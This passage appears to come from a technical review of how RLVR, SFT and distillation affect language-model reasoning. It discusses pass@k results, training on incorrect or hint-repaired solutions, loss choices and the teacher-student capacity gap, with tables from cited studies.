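Kim and colleagues examined why RLVR raises accuracy without raising pass@256. They grouped the MATH training problems by how many of 256 attempts Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math got right before RLVR. Average accuracy rose by 36.6 percentage points on problems it had solved 65–128 times, 24.7 points on those it had solved 17–64 times, and 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times. After RLVR, the model failed all 256 attempts at three of the 18 test problems in this last group.

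GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 92% of the time. At a success rate of 40%, this happens less than 2% of the time. Easier problems therefore supply most of the updates, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, those updates can make rare correct solutions to harder problems even rarer.

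Kim and colleagues then tested whether plain SFT could reproduce the gain from RLVR. In separate runs, they trained the base model on its own correct answers and on those of its RLVR-trained version. They repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-3B, and the table gives accuracy in percent for both model sizes.

| Model and training | 1.5B, training problems | 1.5B, test problems | 3B, training problems | 3B, test problems |
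|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0 | 62.6 | 59.3 | 54.9 |
| Base model, SFT on its own answers | 74.7 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 58.7 |
| Base model, SFT on the RLVR model's answers | 80.5 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 64.5 |
| RLVR model | 80.9 | 74.8 | 67.9 | 63.6 |
| RLVR model, SFT on its own answers | 84.4 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 64.4 |

Training the smaller base model on its own correct answers added 10.7 points on the training problems but only 0.8 on the new problems in the test. Training it on the RLVR model's answers instead added 11.6 points on the test, almost all of the 12.2-point gap between the two models. In the 3B experiment, the student slightly outscored the RLVR model it had learned from.

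The gain from a training procedure can therefore be passed on through the trained model's outputs. RLVR produced the improved model, and ordinary SFT on that model's answers then gave a fresh copy of the base model nearly the same benefit. So even if plain SFT matches a more complex procedure in the filtered-output control, that procedure may still have been necessary to produce the examples. The experiment also shows that a useful teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student or have seen more text in pretraining.

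Why the RLVR model's answers were better is less clear. Both sets contained only correct answers, and they covered nearly the same problems, because each 1.5B model had solved about 97% of the training problems at least once. The RLVR model's answers were about as long as the base model's and contained fewer words associated with reflection, such as "wait" and "alternatively".

Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR had produced high-quality responses that were absent from the base model's distribution. This conclusion seems to contradict Yue and colleagues, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The base model may have been able to write every one of those responses, mixed in with correct answers reached by careless reasoning. A collection with fewer careless answers would be better training material even if none of its answers were new.

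The prompts may also have contributed to the result for the smaller model. Its RLVR version received an instruction to reason step by step, while the base model saw only the problem. Some of the 11.6 points could come from learning the answer style that this instruction produced. Prompts probably don't explain the 3B result, because Kim and colleagues trained that model with only the problem as its prompt. The RLVR model's answers still added 9.6 points there, compared with 3.8 from the base model's own.

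### New knowledge or more data?

Kim and colleagues also asked why distillation can raise pass@256 when RLVR does not. They suspected that a teacher passes on both patterns of reasoning and knowledge of mathematics, and tried to train a student that received only the patterns. They removed every training problem that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math had failed in all 256 attempts. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, then wrote solutions to the remaining problems, and the researchers trained the student on up to four correct solutions per problem.

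This "reasoning-only" student solved 68% of MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, compared with 60% for the base model, but the base model eventually overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Kim and colleagues compared the student with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which started from the same base model and trained on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek. On AIME 2025, the DeepSeek model solved 70.0% of problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). The base model solved 56.7% and did not improve with 512 attempts.

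The two students also differed on the 18 test problems that the base model had solved only one to four times in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only student failed every attempt at seven of them, and the DeepSeek model failed every attempt at two. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation improves capability only when it introduces new knowledge.

Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge. The base model had solved about 7,290 of the 7,500 training problems at least once, so the reasoning-only student trained on at most 29,160 examples. The DeepSeek model trained on at least 27 times as many, and its examples came from a different teacher and a different set of problems. Any of these differences could have raised pass@256 without adding a fact or method that the student had never encountered. The AIME result of 13.3 percentage points is also only four problems on a 30-problem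 test.

A better test would use the same teacher and the same number of examples, and vary only whether the student could already solve the training problems. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, about 740 teacher examples over three rounds were enough to improve Qwen3-8B on problems it had rarely solved, so gains on hard problems don't always require a huge dataset. But some of those examples covered problems the student had just failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether solutions to problems it could already solve would have been enough.

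### Can longer RLVR reach new problems?

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RLVR could eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes whether RLVR teaches new abilities as a debated question and cites work on both sides. On the optimistic side, *ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged training let a model solve problems its base model had failed even with extensive sampling.

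*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, so RLVR had made existing successes more frequent. In another experiment, training had appeared to level off, but 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a scoring rule that was lenient about formatting. Longer training can therefore improve more than answer formatting, but higher accuracy alone does not show that the model can solve problems it never could before.

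The clearest case for new ability comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. It learned rules for replacing a symbol with a string of symbols and for reversing the replacement. It then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

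The model needed shortcuts that combined several rules. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", then "bae" can reduce directly to "a". The model's original training contained no such shortcuts. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. Because the researchers knew all the rules, a program could check whether each shortcut was valid.

Before RLVR, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500. Repeatedly training the model on its own successful solutions led to faster improvement than RLVR at first, but levelled off well below RLVR on the hardest problems.

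Self-training fell behind because it copied everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compares successes with failures. Suppose a group contains $G$ responses to one problem, of which $n$ are correct, and a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the correct responses and $k^-$ of the incorrect ones. The pressure on that step is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n},$$

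the share of correct responses that contain the step minus the share of incorrect ones that do. In a group of 16 with four correct responses, an invalid step might appear in two of the correct ones and nine of the twelve incorrect ones. The result is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages the step. Self-training would still use both correct responses that contain it as examples.

This explanation may also apply to Kim and colleagues' experiment. Their self-training kept correct answers whatever the quality of the reasoning, while RLVR could penalise habits that were more common in wrong answers. But they ran only one round of self-training, so part of the gap could come from RLVR's repeated training on new attempts.

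Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a pretrained language model. They trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which are networks of logical operations. After RLVR, the model produced compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with different variables and in one type of problem that had never required them during training.

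RLVR can therefore build new procedures when a model already knows the individual steps. This is a narrower ability than learning mathematics the model doesn't know. The problems were hard largely because the token limit ruled out the ordinary solution. In the artificial task, 60% of the training problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts, so the model had successes to learn from at the start. Competition mathematics may have fewer easy problems that lead towards the hard ones.

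Developers can also create those first successes with a little help from a teacher. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model 256 attempts at each training problem. A teacher then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it. After SFT on these solutions, they trained the model with GRPO on problems suited to its level. They ran this cycle three times.

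On average, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training with this method, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so chance cannot explain most of the 226.

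Results varied widely between models around these averages. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, higher than the 33.3% it reached with the teacher's help, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0% on single attempts at AIME 2025, whereas Xu and colleagues measured about 18% for the same model on AIME 2025 and 2026 together. The test conditions may have lowered the untrained model's scores, in which case training could have raised pass@256 partly by helping the model finish its answers or format them correctly.

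Because a teacher took part, these results do not show what RLVR can do alone. They suggest that a few dozen demonstrations can matter if they turn a problem with no successes into one that RLVR can learn from. The main comparison does not separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of choosing problems at the right level.

### Correct answers without a stronger model

A teacher can help just by supplying correct answers to problems the student gets wrong. In some tasks, a program can do this instead. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict what short Lua programs would print. The model wrote the programs itself and predicted each output four times. If any prediction was wrong, the program went into the training set with its true output, found by running it in a Lua interpreter.

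This differs from self-training as other studies define it, because the model trains on the interpreter's answers and can learn from a problem it has never solved. It also differs from ordinary distillation, because the interpreter supplies only the output, without any reasoning.

Each round added twice as many programs as the last, for totals of 300, 900 and 2,100. Training restarted from the original model each round and used all the programs collected so far. Schröder ran the whole process four times and then tested the models on 2,340 new programs.

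| Training | Training programs | Test programs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.3% |
| One round | 300 | 8.7% |
| Two rounds | 900 | 13.8% |
| Three rounds | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| One run, programs chosen by the original model | 900 | 12.4% |
| One run, programs chosen by the original model | 2,100 | 14.6% |

Accuracy doubled without a stronger model, and most of the gain came from the amount of correctly labelled data. The repeated rounds may have added little. When the original model wrote and selected all 2,100 programs, a single training run reached 14.6%, which is 2.1 points below the result from repeated rounds. The 95% interval for that difference is −0.2 to 4.6 points, so it could be zero.

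The first round shows how the choice of test can create a false gain. An earlier test used only programs that the original model had repeatedly failed to predict. On that test, one round appeared to raise correct answers from 12 to between 92 and 131 out of 889. On the new test, which Schröder did not select this way, the first round added only 0.4 points, and the interval included zero. The expansion rate has a similar problem, because it also starts from a model's failures and counts any later success as progress.

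The training also did not take the model beyond what it could already work out. All these tests required an immediate answer. When the original model was allowed to reason first, it answered at least 47.3% of the new test correctly, nearly three times the trained model's score. The interpreter's answers taught the model to predict, without reasoning, some outputs it could probably already have worked out.

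In an earlier series, Schröder used reinforcement learning on the model's own predictions instead of training it on the interpreter's outputs. The first round changed the score on the 889-program test by only two to four programs per run. The model can learn little from a reward for correct predictions on this kind of test because it almost never predicts correctly, whereas the interpreter can provide the right answer every time.

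## Which properties of the teacher's examples matter

Most of the studies described so far kept only the teacher's solutions that reached the right answer. This filter also removes every problem the teacher never solved. In mathematics, wrong solutions often do less harm than the standard practice of discarding them suggests, and the filter can remove useful problems.

### Training on wrong solutions

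In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher, Qwen3-4B, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. An answer checker sorted them into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. The researchers then used SFT to train one copy of each student on only the correct solutions and another on only the incorrect ones. The table gives the average percentage of correct attempts on five mathematics benchmarks.

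| Student | Untrained | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these students and two versions of the training loss, training on incorrect solutions produced 94.7% of the gain from training on correct ones. The shortfall was largest for Llama, which got about 79% of the gain with the ordinary loss, the version shown in the table.

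Many of the wrong solutions were nearly right. One problem was to find the product of 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The correct solution rewrites each factor as $(n+1)/n$, cancels neighbouring terms and gets 502. The incorrect one uses the same method but starts at $n = 2$ instead of $n = 1$ and gets 503/2, so a student trained to imitate it is still trained on the right method. Yu, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies best to small errors like this one and may not hold for reasoning that breaks down completely.

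The students did not simply memorise the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base initially solved 13.1% of its training problems. It solved 34.6% after training on incorrect solutions and 36.4% after training on correct ones.

However, the incorrect set was also 16% larger than the correct one, and it must have had a larger share of hard problems, since the teacher gets those wrong most often. Training on harder problems could have offset some of the harm from the errors. Using one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem would have matched the sets in size and difficulty.

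Yu, Liang and colleagues propose that students mainly learn how to organise and sustain a long solution, using knowledge they already have. Their best evidence comes from students trained on science questions. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 44.6% on the mathematics benchmarks after training on correct science solutions and 43.7% after training on incorrect ones, slightly more than after training on mathematics. The pass@16 results also support this explanation. Before training, the model solved 62.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct mathematics solutions raised that only to 69.6%, but more than doubled its single-attempt accuracy.

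Part of the gain may have come from correcting formatting errors and failures to stop properly. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.8% on MATH, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 54.9% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B under different test conditions, so some of the untrained models' failures may have been of this kind. Almost any orderly set of solutions could fix these problems, whether or not the answers were right.

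Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, had already found that training on incorrect examples, or removing words associated with reasoning, made little difference to a student's performance. The structure of the solution mattered much more. Shuffling the steps so that they no longer followed from one another hurt performance much more than including wrong answers did. This fits the example of the product, where every step after the mistake follows from the one before.

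### Where errors do more harm

On some tasks, training on wrong solutions works worse than training on correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compared human solutions with correct and flawed solutions written by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two of the students.

| Student | GSM8K, human | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, correct | Countdown, flawed | Countdown, correct |
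|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 22 | 30 | 30 | 13 | 30 |
| Llama, 8B | 25 | 49 | 48 | 18 | 34 |

On school mathematics, training on flawed solutions worked as well as training on correct ones, but on the number game Countdown it gave about half the accuracy that correct ones did. This is likely because a flawed solution to a word problem can still show a useful method, while a flawed Countdown solution mostly shows giving up on the search too early. Wrong Countdown solutions did no harm in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, but there reinforcement learning followed SFT and could correct what the student had copied.

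Software tasks may fall in between, since a failed repair can contain many sensible steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the teacher's failed attempts but used a critic model to mark the harmful steps and excluded those steps from the training loss. Students trained this way fixed 32.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.9% for students trained only on successful attempts. The benefit is small and depends on the critic correctly identifying the harmful steps.

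An answer checker also accepts solutions with bad reasoning if the final answer is right. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati deliberately created such examples in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025). Their student models answered questions about a short text after first naming the type of question and then quoting the relevant fact. In one training set both steps were correct, and in another both were wrong, but the final answer was always right. A third set contained only answers. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each student answered correctly.

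| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA (simple deductions) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
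| bAbI QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on wrong steps gave better results than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, and lowered scores by 2.7 to 8.2 points in the other four. The experiment is weak evidence about long reasoning, because these steps were short and formulaic and the students could often do without them. In five of the seven cases, training on answers alone worked better than adding correct steps. Students cannot skip the steps so easily in competition problems, where the answer usually depends on them.

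A model's reasoning can also get worse while its answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined 784 medical questions that a model answered correctly both before and after distillation. Errors made up 22.1% of its classifiable reasoning steps before distillation and 37.5% afterwards. Filtering by final answer cannot detect this increase, which matters if a doctor will read the reasoning.

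### How many problems, and which ones

Developers usually collect examples from as many problems as they can. To test whether this is necessary, Yu, Liang and colleagues sampled six sets of 64,000 solutions from the teacher, ranging from 128 solutions to each of 500 problems to four solutions to each of 16,000, and kept the correct ones. For each of the four students, average accuracy varied by at most 1.5 points across the six sets, and the smallest student did best with the 500-problem set.

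They also trained students on problems the students could already solve, meaning those a student had answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base, and the teacher wrote enough solutions to each to match the size of the main training set. The students improved about as much as they did with 3,000 randomly chosen problems. Since the students could already solve these problems, new answers to them cannot explain much of the gain. This result concerns average accuracy. Kim and colleagues' student, which also trained only on problems within its reach, gained accuracy but did not keep an advantage at large numbers of attempts.

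The teacher in these experiments, Qwen3-4B, was smaller than its students, with 4 billion parameters to their 8 and 14 billion. Its advantage was more training. 46.3% of its solutions to the 3,000 problems were correct, compared with 13.1% for the base model of the same size.

Some developers do the opposite and discard problems the student can solve. *ScaleDiff* (2025) removes a problem if the base model's answer already matches the teacher's. In on-policy distillation, *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found a small but consistent benefit from dropping problems that the student always solved. One of its students was a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Easy problems may be enough to teach a base model how to write out its reasoning, but a student that has already learned this probably gains less from them.

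### What the filter throws away

A teacher's failures are concentrated on hard problems, so the filter makes the training set easier as well as smaller. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, tried to keep the hard problems by repairing the failures. Their method, SPLICE, uses a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a tutor. The teacher is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and the student is Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The repair works as follows:

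1. The teacher attempts a problem, and the tutor compares its solution with one written by a person.
2. If the solution fails, the tutor cuts the reasoning back to the last paragraph that made progress.
3. The tutor adds a hint in the teacher's own style. Hints begin with the next goal and become more specific if the teacher stays stuck, up to carrying out a single step.
4. The teacher continues from the hint, and the cycle repeats until the tutor accepts the solution or the budget runs out.

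The final text contains the good beginning, the hint and the successful continuation but, unlike a demonstration of self-correction, not the failed part.

The researchers ran SPLICE on 2,500 problems, about two thirds of them proofs. The teacher solved 768 without help, and hints led to accepted solutions for another 1,362. The researchers then trained the same student on five sets of examples. AIME accuracy is an average over 90 problems, and the proof scores come from 1,440 attempts, each graded from 0 to 7.

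| Training set | Examples | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Successful unaided attempts | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| Successful and repaired attempts | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| The same, without damaged examples | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Also without excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

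Filtering for correctness removed 69% of the unaided attempts and did not improve AIME accuracy. Removing errors may still have helped, but the filtered set also had fewer and easier examples, which may have offset the benefit. Training on 768 attempts chosen at random would have shown how much of the result came from size alone.

Repairing the failures did not clearly improve AIME accuracy by itself. Training on all 2,130 solutions gained 1.0 point over training on the unfiltered attempts (95% interval −2.4 to 4.3). The higher figure of 64.4%, a gain of 3.9 points (1.0 to 6.9), came after Mahdavi and colleagues removed 121 damaged examples, most of which had lost text when the system shortened them. The benefit on proofs was clearer and appeared even before this cleaning. Defects such as missing text, which an answer checker would not detect, can apparently matter as much as wrong answers.

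The comparison favours repair in two respects. First, the tutor was stronger than both the teacher and the student and had a human solution to work from, so the repaired examples contained outside information. Second, the teacher had only one unaided attempt at each problem. Mahdavi and colleagues write that the set of 768 cannot grow, but they also say that a failure meant a stalled attempt and not necessarily a problem beyond the teacher. Ordinary rejection sampling, with several attempts per problem, would have kept more problems.

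More attempts will not recover every discarded problem. *HEAL* (2026), which also uses hints to recover them, reports that Qwen3-32B failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of hard problems from AIME 2025.

Giving the teacher the answer takes less compute than other ways of getting solutions to such problems, but it can harm the student. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) found that students improved when the teacher was given the correct answer only for problems it had got wrong. Students got worse when the teacher was given the answer to every problem and had to explain it. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites another controlled study, by Lee and colleagues, in which solutions written backwards from a known answer harmed distillation even though the answer was correct. A teacher given the answer can write a plausible justification for it instead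 of deriving it.

### Solutions written for people

When no available model can solve a problem, a human expert can act as the teacher. However, an expert's correct solution can still be a bad training example. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Didactic to Constructive*, collected human solutions to 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 32 attempts. Plain SFT on these solutions made the model much better at the training problems but worse at new ones.

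Experts write for readers who can fill in the gaps, so they leave out routine calculations and rarely show how they found the method. A student trained to write this way skips steps it needs. *Shape of Thought* supports this explanation, since human solutions became better training examples after a language model paraphrased them. At the start of training, the students also predicted the human text less well than they predicted flawed solutions written by a model.

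In DAIL, a method by Mendes and colleagues, a copy of the student reads the expert's solution and rewrites it in full as though solving the problem alone. The rewritten solutions were about four times as long as the originals. When the student was Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, the rewrites kept referring to the expert's solution. The researchers therefore let the student propose each token without seeing that solution, and replaced the token only if the copy that could see it gave the token a probability below 0.8.

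Rewriting brought back the problem of false justifications, so DAIL also changes the training loss. Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_t \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{part}}) \Big]$$

over the rewritten solutions. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\text{full}}$ is a frozen copy that sees the whole expert solution, and $\pi_{\text{part}}$ is a frozen copy that sees only a list of its intermediate results. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, and $\gamma$ was 0.1. The first term pulls the student towards a model that has the full argument. The second pushes it away from one that has to jump between results without knowing how they connect.

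On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard problems, the untrained student had a pass@128 of 41.0%. Training with only the first term raised this to 44.0%, and training with both raised it to 46.0%. The full gain is five problems, though DAIL also improved results on the other mathematics tests. Ordinary SFT on the rewritten solutions did worse than DAIL on new problems, despite higher accuracy on the training problems.

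The student also needed the expert's explanation. When it saw only the final answer and wrote its own explanation, training on the result lowered its performance. RLVR on the same 417 problems also lowered pass@k. DAIL gave mixed results with weaker reasoning models, including a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, probably because they could not expand the proofs in their training set without leaving gaps.

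### Choosing among correct solutions

Kim and colleagues' experiment showed that two sets of correct answers can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) ran into the same problem in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*. Training a teacher by reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of responses, which developers usually throw away before paying to generate new ones with the finished teacher. To save money, the researchers kept the earlier responses and trained students on them instead.

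Students trained on one correct saved response per problem, chosen at random, scored 1.95 points lower in mathematics and 4.44 points lower in programming than students trained on new correct responses from the finished teacher. In mathematics, the new set contained up to eight responses per problem, so its size may explain some of the gap. In programming, both sets had one response per problem. Many of the saved responses came from early in the teacher's training, before its responses had developed all their later patterns.

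For each problem, Tiwari and colleagues chose the correct response with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher. With SFT, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 1.5 points over random choice, while sorting the problems from easy to hard added only 0.2 points. Choosing the response most probable under the student added roughly another point in mathematics, but required running every saved response through every student. Each setting had a single training run, so differences this small are uncertain.

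The failed responses were useful too. After a short round of SFT on the easiest problems, the researchers trained students to prefer a correct response over a failed one to the same problem. Average results were then within 0.4 points of those from new teacher responses in mathematics and 0.9 points above them in programming. Yu, Liang and colleagues, by contrast, trained students to imitate wrong solutions.

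### Length and the training loss

The best examples for one loss can be poor examples for another. Yu, Liang and colleagues compared the ordinary SFT loss, which sums $-\log p$ over the tokens, with a newer one that sums $-p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for each token. For each token, the ordinary loss has a gradient $1/p$ times as large, which is twice as large when $p$ is 0.5 and 100 times as large when $p$ is 0.01.

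They used three sets of mathematics solutions. The short solutions came from a public collection and averaged 426 tokens. Qwen3-4B generated the medium solutions, which averaged 1,337 tokens, and the long ones, which averaged 9,062 tokens and often revisited earlier reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Short, $-\log p$ | Short, $-p$ | Medium, $-\log p$ | Medium, $-p$ | Long, $-\log p$ | Long, $-p$ |
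|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

Training on short solutions with the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, left Qwen2.5-7B no better than before and made Llama worse. Training on the same solutions with $-p$ improved both models. For long solutions, $-\log p$ worked better than $-p$. Yu, Liang and colleagues suggest that improbable tokens in short solutions are mostly quirks of wording, while in long ones they include important steps, such as abandoning an approach or deciding to stop. After training on long solutions, Qwen2.5-7B wrote more than twice as much with $-p$ as with $-\log p$.

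The short solutions also came from different problems and authors, so the table is better evidence about the losses than about length. It complicates the filtered-output control, which normally uses the ordinary loss. If plain SFT on a teacher's short answers fails, the student may still be able to learn something from them with a small change to the loss.

### When filtering should matter

Filtering out incorrect solutions removes more problems when the teacher fails often and gets few attempts. If a teacher solves each problem 30% of the time, one attempt per problem leaves 70% of the problems without a correct solution, but eight attempts leave only about 6%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so filtering mostly removes the hardest ones. Extra attempts, or hints given only after a failure, then help more than a stricter filter. If the aim is just to teach a base model to write out its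 reasoning, losing those problems may have almost no effect.

Keeping wrong solutions should do the most harm when the examples are short. If an example contains only an answer, the student has nothing else to learn from, so a wrong answer is useless or harmful. A thousand-token solution with one mistake can still contain hundreds of correct steps. Tasks like Countdown are an exception, because a longer wrong solution to them may just be a longer failed search.

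Students that have already had a lot of training probably need better examples than base models do. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned student in the comparison of correct and incorrect solutions, lost the largest share of the gain when the solutions were wrong. Plain imitation of experts made another instruction-tuned model worse. But these students came from different model families and trained on different data, and no experiment varied only the amount of earlier training.

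The experiments with wrong solutions also make it less surprising that removing the teacher's wrong answers did little to improve plain SFT in the RISE control.

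## How the gap between teacher and student affects the gain

A teacher much stronger than its student can solve more problems, but its solutions may be harder for the student to imitate. Researchers use the term "capacity gap" for cases where a stronger teacher produces a worse student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) lists reports of the effect going back to 2016. The early studies trained students on the teacher's full output probabilities. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed a rule for predicting the best teacher size from the student's size, but its students were cut-down copies of their teachers, whereas most developers distil between two models that were trained separately.

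### Distillation during pretraining

The most systematic evidence on full probabilities comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens without a teacher, the loss is roughly

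$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $E$ is the part that no model can remove and the other constants come from fitting the formula to real training runs. For a model of fixed size, more data shrinks only the term with $D$, so the loss approaches a floor set by $N$. Distillation can bring a student towards a low loss with less data, but Busbridge and colleagues found that it cannot beat ordinary training once both have enough data or compute.

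Distillation uses compute more efficiently than training the student directly only if two conditions hold. The student's training budget must be below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and the teacher must already exist or have uses beyond training this one student.

The capacity gap appeared in these experiments too. As the teacher improved, the student's loss first fell and then rose. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher trained for longer helped as much as a larger one with the same loss. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a difference in learning capacity, which depends only partly on size and covers both what a model can represent and how well training can find it. Their results concern web text and full probabilities, so they do not show how a student will respond to a few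 thousand finished solutions.

### Small students and long solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for a capacity gap in plain SFT on finished solutions. They trained ten students on solutions to problems from MATH. They compared short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with long, reflective ones by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size. They also compared a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks for eight of the students, all instruction-tuned.

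| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
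| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did worse with long solutions than with short ones, while all the larger students did better. Some of the differences are too large to be due to chance. On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41.6% with long solutions and 52.3% with short ones.

The evidence that small students need small teachers is much weaker. The 72B teacher was worse for only three of the five small students. The largest deficit was 3.5 points, for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most of it came from AMC, a competition test with 40 problems, where the student solved seven after training with the smaller teacher and two after training with the larger one. Li and colleagues also compared large and small teachers from the Gemma and Llama families. Over the ten comparisons with small students, the average difference was close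 to zero.

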